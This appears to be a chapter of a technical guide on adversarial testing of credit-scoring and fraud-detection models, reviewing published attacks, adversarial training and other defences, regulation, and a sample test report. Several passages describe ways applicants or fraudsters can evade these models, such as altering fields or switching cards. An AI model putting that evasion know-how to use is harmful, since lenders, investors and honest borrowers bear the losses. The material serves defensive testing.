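The first of the constrained attacks on credit models targeted a real system at BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues worked with the bank and reported the attack in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020). When a payment would take a customer's account below zero, the system approves the overdraft or suggests refusing it. It had processed more than 400,000 requests over 30 months. Its model, a random forest of 500 trees, uses 46 features, and the researchers treated 16 of them as open to manipulation.

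The first three attacks tested were existing ones that ignore the bank's data rules. Two of them, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, used a neural surrogate. Carlini-Wagner changed the most decisions, 80.0% of those it targeted, but none of the three produced a valid request.

The researchers' own attack, CoEvA2, is an evolutionary search that scores each candidate request on four weighted goals: obeying the rules (weight 1,000), raising the overdraft amount (100), lowering the predicted risk (2) and staying close to the original request (1). They ran it on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected.

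| Result of the search | With the amount goal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid request that the model approved | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| The same, for more than 1,000 currency units | 8.45% | 0% |

Without the amount goal, the search found valid requests that the model approved slightly more often, but none exceeded 1,000 currency units. Counting only valid approvals would have ranked this harmless version of the attack above the harmful one.

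The paper also reports more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, but these came from only about 340 of the original requests, because the search keeps 40 candidates at a time and can find many variations on the same request. The 8.45% is therefore a better measure of the bank's exposure. Ghamizi and colleagues don't estimate the total loss.

The bank's human check would not have stopped these attacks, because employees review, and can overrule, only the model's rejections. Approved requests go through without review, and the bank finds out only later whether the customer repaid. The experiment included no employees.

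The attack also had far more access than a customer would. It used the model's scores, and each search tested up to 400,000 candidates. The full run of 4,000 searches took about 24 days on the bank's server. A customer with only a few attempts would probably do much worse.

Simonetto and colleagues switched to public Lending Club data for the successor attack, MOEVA, so other researchers can repeat the experiments. But MOEVA dropped the goal of raising the amount, as did the later attack in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, so a large bad loan counts the same as a small one in their success rates.

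### Human reviewers

Cartella and colleagues took more account of human review. They assumed that an investigator would mainly check 10 of the 20 fields in a German Credit application, such as the loan's purpose and amount. They changed the attacks' distance measure so that altering a checked field counted as a larger change.

Boundary Attack originally altered 592 checked fields across the 82 risky applications the model had caught. It altered 214 with the new measure, and 228 when the researchers also froze the fields an applicant can't edit. ZOO altered 153 under those same conditions, fewer than two per application. Every attack still succeeded on every application, which would reduce the model's recall on the test set from 91% to zero.

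No investigator reviewed any of these applications. Changing fewer fields might make an attack harder to notice, but an investigator could still catch a single change that doesn't fit the rest of the application.

Cartella and colleagues' test on a live fraud system came closer to including human review, since the system sends risky transactions to staff. The system automatically accepted 6 of 44 altered frauds, or 13.6%, with a 95% range from about 6% to 27%. They don't report what the staff decided about the other 38, or whether the system would have accepted any of the six without the changes.

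A full estimate needs both the share of altered frauds that the system accepts and the share that its reviewers let through. Suppose 100 altered frauds reach a system that accepts 14 and sends 86 to reviewers. If the reviewers let through one in ten, about nine more succeed, for a total of about 23. The reviewers' error rate should be measured on altered frauds mixed into their normal work, because an attack that lowers the fraud score may also make the payment look more innocent to a person.

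### Card fraud with a price on each change

Melo and colleagues modelled a card fraudster's choices more realistically. They interviewed fraud experts and gave each possible change a cost, scaled so that making every change at its maximum totals 100.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as an IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of the payment | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
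| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The changes also had to carry through to the features the detector computes. If a card's payments in the past hour total $1,200, including the current payment of $100, cutting that payment to $50 lowers the total to $1,150. Switching to a new card resets the counts of recent payments.

With 500 random tries per fraud, the success rate rose from about 20% with a small budget to 80% with a large one. It jumped when the budget could cover a new card number. Fraudsters already switch cards when a bank blocks one, so part of this damage comes from a known tactic that needs no optimisation.

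Moderate attacks reduced the detector's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. The researchers measured performance with a partial AUC, which covers only the settings that flag up to 1% of genuine payments. This measure fits a fraud team's work much better than accuracy does.

The success rate doesn't measure how much money was lost. The attacks could cut a payment to 2% of its original amount or raise it to five times the original. A $200 fraud that succeeded only as a $4 payment counted the same as one that succeeded in full. An attack on a fraud also counted as successful if any of the 500 tries worked, whereas Lunghi and colleagues counted every failed submission against the attacker. The experiment had no human reviewers.

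### False statements and real changes

A lender's loss also depends on how the applicant's record changed. Someone who reports a false income is as likely to default as before, while someone who pays off a debt may have become a safer borrower. An attack algorithm alters the numbers in the record the same way whether the change is false or real.

The FGSM attack on the invented four-feature credit model combined false changes with a real one. The applicant lowered the predicted risk of default from 0.65 to 0.50 by overstating income and employment and borrowing about $2,950 less. If the model's weights reflect real causes of default, the smaller loan alone lowers the risk to about 0.60. On a $10,000 loan with 60% lost on default, the lender would expect to lose $3,000 but would actually lose about $3,600 on average.

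A real change in a borrower's circumstances can also improve a score without making the borrower safer. In the German Credit application where changing one field turned a refusal into an acceptance, the field changed from a checking account holding less than 200 Deutschmarks to no checking account. An applicant could lie about this or actually close the account. Closing it would make the application truthful but would not help the applicant repay.

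| What the borrower does | Risk of default | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a false income | Unchanged | The lender or its investors, and later honest borrowers |
| Closes an account only to improve the score | Probably unchanged | The same people, although nobody lied |
| Pays off a debt | Usually lower | Nobody, if the score improves no more than the risk does |

If a borrower lies and then defaults, the lender loses the unpaid part of the loan. In peer-to-peer lending, where individual investors fund the loans, the loss usually falls on them and not on the platform. Lenders may respond to such losses by raising rates or tightening approval thresholds, which is one way that manipulation harms honest borrowers, a concern Niewzwaag and colleagues also raise. The borrower who lied can also end up with a debt they can't afford, a damaged credit record or a prosecution. If the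 borrower repays, the lender loses only the extra interest it would have charged for the true risk.

When a company falsifies its accounts, the investors and banks that relied on them lose money. Raff and colleagues note that journalists and investor meetings, as well as auditors, can expose such a fraud.

Lenders often want borrowers to respond to a score, for example by paying down a credit card because the lender rewards it. *Counter-Empirical Attacking based on Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Time-Relevant Scoring System* (2023) describes how platforms use scores to encourage the behaviour they want.

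Research on strategic applicants doesn't always distinguish manipulation from changes that make a borrower safer. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) simulates applicants who adjust to a lender's model while the lender keeps updating it. They can change their credit use, number of open credit lines and number of property loans, but not their age. The paper calls all these changes manipulation, although using less of one's available credit can also make a borrower safer.

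A borrower may be able to change a credit model's output without lying. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, studied models that read loan descriptions written by peer-to-peer borrowers and found that small changes in wording could substantially alter the outputs while keeping the meaning the same. If such a change gets a bad loan approved, the lender bears the loss and has no false statement to hold against the borrower.

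A tester can handle these cases by separating the changeable fields that record a borrower's statements from those that record behaviour. If an attack changes only statements or their wording, the borrower's original outcome still applies, so a defaulter whom the model now approves counts as a loss. If it changes behaviour, the original outcome may no longer apply, and counting the whole loan as lost would overstate the damage.

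To find out how much a real change reduces risk, the lender can compare the repayment records of borrowers who made the change with those of similar borrowers who didn't. This comparison is imperfect because people who pay off debts may already be more careful with money. In a stronger test, the lender would offer a randomly chosen group of borrowers help with making the change, then compare the default rate of everyone offered help with that of everyone not offered it.

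## Strengthening the model and testing it again

A tester who finds a costly weakness can recommend changing the model, the checks around it, or both. After any change, the tester has to compute new attacks, because an attack fitted to the old model may fail on the new one even if the new one is just as weak.

### Training on attacked records

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

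minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the model's loss the most. The minimum is ordinary training of the parameters θ, but on the attacked records with their correct labels. The program attacks a batch of records, updates the model, and attacks the next batch using the new parameters. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven gradients per record instead of one.

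In the invented four-feature credit model, a logistic regression, the applicant controls income, loan amount and months employed, whose absolute weights add up to 2.1. With ε = 0.1, the worst attack lowers a defaulter's logit by 0.21. For the applicant with a logit of 0.62, that raises the loss from 0.43 to 0.51. This training can reduce the worst-case loss by shrinking the three weights and making the model rely more on past delinquencies, which the applicant can't edit.

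The training attack should obey the same mask and constraints as the test, or some of the training will be wasted on records that nobody could submit. A single-step attack takes little compute, but its changes are so uniform that a model may learn to recognise them instead of becoming harder to fool. Iterated attacks take more compute, and their changes vary more between records. For tree models, the attack needs a search that uses the model's scores.

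### Five training attacks against four test attacks

In September 2026, Niewzwaag and colleagues published results for every combination of training attack and test attack in peer-to-peer lending. They used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and three types of model: a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a transformer adapted to tabular data.

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool could change four fields: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance (mostly credit-card debt) and the share of available credit in use. FGSM and PGD had a perturbation budget of 0.1, with each field scaled from 0 to 1, while DeepFool had no budget. PGD took 40 steps. The fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, used no gradients. It set a random tenth of the values to their minimum or maximum, and could also change the loan's purpose or the ZIP code.

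The researchers trained one version of each model on unaltered loans and five on 80% unaltered and 20% attacked loans. The "mixed" version combined all four attacks. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the logistic regression, the neural network and the transformer, in that order. FGSM has no column because its results were within 0.005 of PGD's in every row.

| Trained on | Unaltered test | PGD test | DeepFool test | Noise test |
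|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans | 0.904, 0.901, 0.905 | 0.862, 0.872, 0.868 | 0.870, 0.878, 0.856 | 0.861, 0.855, 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.898, 0.897, 0.901 | 0.947, 0.954, 0.980 | 0.909, 0.891, 0.894 | 0.855, 0.852, 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.898, 0.895, 0.902 | 0.948, 0.959, 0.976 | 0.910, 0.895, 0.911 | 0.855, 0.854, 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.901, 0.900, 0.903 | 0.918, 0.889, 0.894 | 0.904, 0.901, 0.907 | 0.858, 0.853, 0.864 |
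| Noise | 0.903, 0.898, 0.904 | 0.864, 0.862, 0.864 | 0.861, 0.872, 0.853 | 0.863, 0.873, 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.900, 0.899, 0.903 | 0.929, 0.915, 0.979 | 0.906, 0.898, 0.917 | 0.858, 0.867, 0.875 |

Training on either FGSM or PGD protected the models against both, but these models scored slightly worse than the originals under random corruption. Training on noise helped a little against noise and hardly at all against gradient attacks. Mixed training gave the transformer nearly the best result in every column, and the researchers recommend it when a lender doesn't know how applicants will attack.

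AUROC does not show how adversarial training changes who gets a loan. On unaltered data, the FGSM-trained transformer caught 68.4% of defaulters, down from 75.9%, and refused 11.4% of good borrowers, down from 16.0%. Part of the apparent gain in accuracy therefore comes from the model being more lenient. The mixed version stayed close to the original, catching 75.0% of defaulters and refusing 15.7% of good borrowers. A lender comparing versions should first adjust their thresholds so that each refuses the same share of good borrowers.

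The researchers repeated the study on loans from another platform, Prosper, with about 3,900 loans in each test fold. The neural network's AUROC under PGD attack rose from 0.587 to 0.822 with PGD training and to 0.758 with mixed training. The transformer gained much less from PGD training, rising from 0.643 to 0.716.

### When a defence looks too good

The FGSM-trained transformer ranked attacked loans more accurately than unaltered ones, with an AUROC of 0.980 against 0.901. That should make a tester suspicious, because an applicant can always submit the unaltered application, so a well-run attack never improves the model's performance. Melo and colleagues built this limit into their fraud tests, where performance under attack can at best equal performance without one.

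Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts the fields by a fixed amount and that the model learns to detect the shift. The share of good borrowers approved was the same with and without the gradient attacks, so these attacks altered only defaulters. Any trace of the attack therefore identified the applicant as a defaulter. Adding similarly altered records of good borrowers to the training data would remove that clue.

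Recognising the shift can't fully explain the logistic regression's results. After FGSM training, it caught 71.0% of unaltered defaulters and 86.8% of attacked ones. A fresh FGSM attack on a linear model can only lower a defaulter's logit, so the model should catch no more attacked defaulters than unaltered ones. The most likely explanation is that the researchers computed the test attacks against an earlier model and did not rebuild them after retraining. If so, the grid measures protection against an attacker with an outdated copy of the model, and a new white-box attack might do much more damage.

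This kind of training could harm honest borrowers. If the old attack raises the retrained logistic regression's estimate of defaulters' risk, the effect of at least one of the four fields has probably reversed. An honest borrower with a higher income might then get a worse score.

The size of the attack is also unclear. The highest income in the raw data is $8.7 million, so an attack limited to a tenth of the range could change an applicant's income by up to $870,000. The researchers removed extreme values but describe the cut-offs only in general terms. If the highest remaining income were $250,000, the limit would be $25,000. Lenders also usually get revolving balances from a credit bureau, so an applicant would have to pay down the debt rather than just misreport it.

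An AUROC of 0.90 is high for these loans. Simonetto and colleagues reported 0.72 on the same lender's data, and the Prosper models scored about 0.70, so one of the inputs may reveal the outcome. If the gradient attacks couldn't change that input, as with the ZIP code, all the models would look more robust than they are.

### FraudBench's defences

In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues tested defences against attacks that stayed within the data's rules and the mutability mask, except on CCFD, which has no meaningful rules. The table gives PR-AUC under attack.

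| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

The Lending Club result is the clearest. Because 20% of the loans are bad, a random ranking would score about 0.20, and the undefended network scored below that under attack. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316, slightly above the 0.308 that the undefended network scored with no attack. The defence table doesn't show how the retrained network performs on unaltered loans, so it is unknown whether the defence reduces performance on them. The training and test attacks were both versions of CAPGD, and a different kind of search might still find weaknesses.

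The gains on IEEE-CIS (0.041) and Sparkov (0.076) are smaller. They exceed the standard deviations between random seeds, which are at most 0.033 and 0.052, but not by much. On CCFD the variation is so large that the ranking of the defences means very little.

Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. The attack moves each value by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely triggers clipping. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, clipping made the results worse, perhaps because extreme values are useful signs of fraud.

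The ensemble is a separate model, not a repaired version of the neural network, so its column compares different models. Its result still counts against the assumption that combining several models is automatically safer.

### Carrying a change through to derived features

An attack that directly edits a derived feature, such as the number of payments made with a card in the past day, may produce a value that no set of payments could give. Melo and colleagues therefore change only the raw fields, then update everything computed from them. Their training method works as follows:

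1. Train a boosted-tree detector on unaltered payments.
2. Pick a sample of frauds, 5% in the final version.
3. Search for changes to the amount, time, card or location that lower each fraud's score, within a cost limit.
4. Recompute the derived features after each change.
5. Put the altered frauds into the training data and add more trees to the model.
6. Attack the validation data afresh. Repeat from step 2 until performance stops improving.

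Totals are easy to update exactly. Moving a payment in time is harder to account for, because different payments then fall within the past hour or day. For a busy merchant, the researchers used the feature's average value at the new time. For a single card, they trained another model to estimate the value. They dropped the features that this model estimated badly, which did not significantly reduce the detector's performance.

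The method prevented the 30% drop that moderate attacks had caused and kept the detectors useful under the strongest ones. On unaltered payments, the retrained detectors did 4% to 7% worse. The measure is the partial AUC, with false alarms capped at 1%, so the lower score means that they missed more fraud. A bank that wanted to catch as much fraud as before would have to wrongly flag more customers.

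Training with a larger attack budget didn't always make the detector more robust. The detector trained with a budget of 30, which is too little to buy a new card number, resisted small attacks better than those trained with larger budgets. The bank should therefore train with the budget it expects an attacker to have. A final test should also recompute the derived features exactly, since the attack might exploit errors in their estimated values.

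### Detecting altered transaction histories

Fursov and colleagues tried two defences for models that read a customer's whole transaction history. The first was to retrain the model with attacked histories and their correct labels added to the training data. On one of the age datasets, about 15,000 of these histories were enough to protect the model against most of the attacks, each tested separately. Sampling Fool, which replaces transactions with plausible ones from a language model, still worked, though less well.

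The second defence was a separate network that classifies histories as altered or genuine. The table gives its accuracy on equal numbers of each, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Customer leaving | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append, FGSM | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Append, language model | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| Replace, FGSM | 0.493 | 0.946 | 0.800 | 0.953 |
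| Replace, language model (Sampling Fool) | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.661 | 0.422 |

The detector nearly always caught appended purchases, the more realistic kind. But the attacks were designed to fool only the main model. The experiment didn't test whether an attacker who knew about the detector could find purchases that got past both.

Testing on equal numbers of attackers' and honest customers' histories also understates how many of the detector's flags would be false alarms in practice. If one customer in 1,000 attacks, a detector that is right 98.8% of the time on both kinds of history would catch about 99 of the 100 attackers among 100,000 customers. It would also wrongly flag about 1,200 honest customers, or about twelve for every attacker caught.

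### A competition between attackers and defenders

*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between attacks on and defences of a network that predicted loan defaults from bank transactions. Each customer had at least 300 transactions, and an attack could change up to ten of them. In the first phase, 58 participants attacked a model they could inspect, and 42 worked on defences. The ten best from each side then met in a tournament, where attackers didn't know the models.

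With full access, the best attack cut the network's AUROC from about 0.69 to 0.25, and breaking the model took about two weeks. In the tournament, the average drop was only about 0.05. The researchers conclude that keeping the model secret is the most effective defence, and that an owner whose model leaks should act quickly.

They later compared six defended models under seven attacks. The last column gives each model's lowest AUROC.

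| Model | No attack | Ten random changes | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.334 |
| Same network, averaged over nine random samples of the transactions | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.698 |
| One boosted-tree model | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.378 |
| Two boosted-tree models | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.425 |
| Five boosted-tree models, three of them using only features the attack can't change | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.535 |
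| Boosted trees with a filter | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.715 |

The filter is an extra classifier, trained on examples from several attacks, that removes suspicious transactions before the main model scores the rest. It seems to be the best defence here and does not reduce performance on unaltered data. However, none of the seven attacks was built against the filtered model, while the plain network and the single boosted-tree model were each tested against attacks built on an exact copy. The filter's 0.715 is therefore not a worst-case result, and an attacker could choose transactions that pass the filter.

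### Measures outside the model

A firm can also make an attack harder or impossible without retraining the model. The studies covered here give figures for the drawbacks of only one of the four measures below. For the other three, the firm will have to run a trial and count delays, abandoned applications and wrongly blocked customers.

**Using only features that attackers can't change** lowered a boosted-tree model's AUROC from 0.728 to 0.631 in the competition data. A lender using the restricted model would have to refuse more good borrowers to keep defaults at the same level. People with a short credit history would probably suffer most, because the lender would have little other information about them.

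**Verifying stated income** delays honest applicants, and some self-employed or cash-paid workers have no payslips to show. The lender can limit the harm by checking only the applications where income could change the decision. Suppose the lender using the invented four-feature model worries about incomes overstated by up to $12,000, or 0.3 standard deviations. Overstating income by $12,000 lowers the logit by 0.27, so only approved applicants with a predicted risk between 0.43 and 0.50 need to send documents. To lie successfully, an applicant who is checked needs a convincing forged payslip, and the tester should include its cost in the attack budget.

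**Limiting queries** can lock out a genuine customer whose card is declined twice while travelling. Letting customers confirm a payment in the bank's app reduces this problem. A lender can limit the number of rate quotes or round them, but this makes it harder for honest borrowers to compare loans. US lenders must also give refused applicants the main reasons, so they will always reveal some information. Query limits do little against a transfer attack, which the attacker prepares offline.

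**Human review** delays customers, and where fraud is rare, nearly all of those delayed are honest. Reviewers should also see a sample of approved cases, because a successful attack ends in an approval. At the Luxembourg bank that Ghamizi and colleagues studied, staff reviewed only the refusals.

If most successful attacks depend on one field that is easy to verify, verifying it is probably a better first fix than retraining the model. Verification works against any attack on that field, including ones the tester didn't think of.

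### What the rules ask of testers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. It doesn't list trading models as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security measures must address adversarial examples and poisoning. The article sets no perturbation budget or maximum success rate.

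These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the date for standalone high-risk systems, which include credit scorers, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. Once the EU publishes the standards, a system that meets them will be presumed to comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A lender that tests now may therefore have to adapt its report later.

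In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) on 17 April. It recommends that banks match their model controls to the risks they face, and is most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes that the guidance sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, so it can't require a bank to run a particular attack.

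Banking regulators' new model risk management guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models but not generative or agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a boosted-tree fraud detector but not a generative model that reads payslips for a credit scorer. The tester should still attack the payslip reader and the scorer together, because a borrower can attack the scorer by altering a payslip.

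### A model test report

The report below uses the invented lender from the earlier loss estimate, which has 200 applicants who would default. Each default costs the lender $6,000, and each good borrower it loses costs it $900 in profit.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Neural credit scorer, with its version number and decision threshold |
| Realistic attacker | An applicant who sees one decision and can train a surrogate on public loans |
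| Worst case | The same applicant with a copy of the model from an employee |
| Allowed changes | Income, loan amount and months employed, with a price for each and the full constraint list attached |
| Before the attack | The lender approves 40 of the 200 |
| Control | With random changes of the same size, it approves 46 |
| Attacks | Ten gradient steps with five restarts, an evolutionary search on the survivors, and transfer from two surrogates |
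| Worst-case result | The lender approves 100 of the 200, counting an applicant as approved if any attack worked |
| Realistic result | The lender approves 58, using the better surrogate |
| Extra loss in the worst case | $360,000 if all 200 attack, or $36,000 if one in ten does |
| Changes made | Mixed adversarial training, and income checks near the threshold |
| Retest | With every attack rebuilt on the new model, the lender approves 43 before the attack and 61 in the worst case |
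| Cost of the changes | Three more defaults without any attack ($18,000), and six honest applicants who gave up when asked for payslips ($5,400) |
| Not tested | Forged payslips |
| Next test | After any change to the model, threshold, features or application form |

The lender set the new threshold to refuse as many good borrowers as the old one did. The changes cost $23,400 and would save $252,000 if every would-be defaulter attacked with worst-case access, so they pay for themselves if more than about 9% do. The report should show this break-even point because nobody knows the true share.

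### Findings that should block release

Some findings mean that the test can't support a decision, and the tester should fix it and run it again:

- The model catches more attacked bad cases than unaltered ones.
- Someone changed the model, its threshold or its features after the last attack.
- The report relies on a failed gradient attack, but nobody ran a gradient-free or transfer attack to check for gradient masking.
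- The real application or payment form rejects many of the "successful" records.
- The tester attacked a new filter or detector only with examples made before the firm added it.

Other findings mean that the model or its controls aren't ready. A failed white-box test need not be one of them, since few financial models would pass. The firm should hold back the release if:

- the expected loss from the realistic attacker is above a limit that managers set before the test;
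- a cheap change to an unchecked field gets many bad cases approved, and the firm could verify that field;
- the defence makes the model refuse or flag more honest customers than the firm's limit allows, overall or in any group it monitors;
- the model fails the white-box test and the firm can't say who is able to download it.
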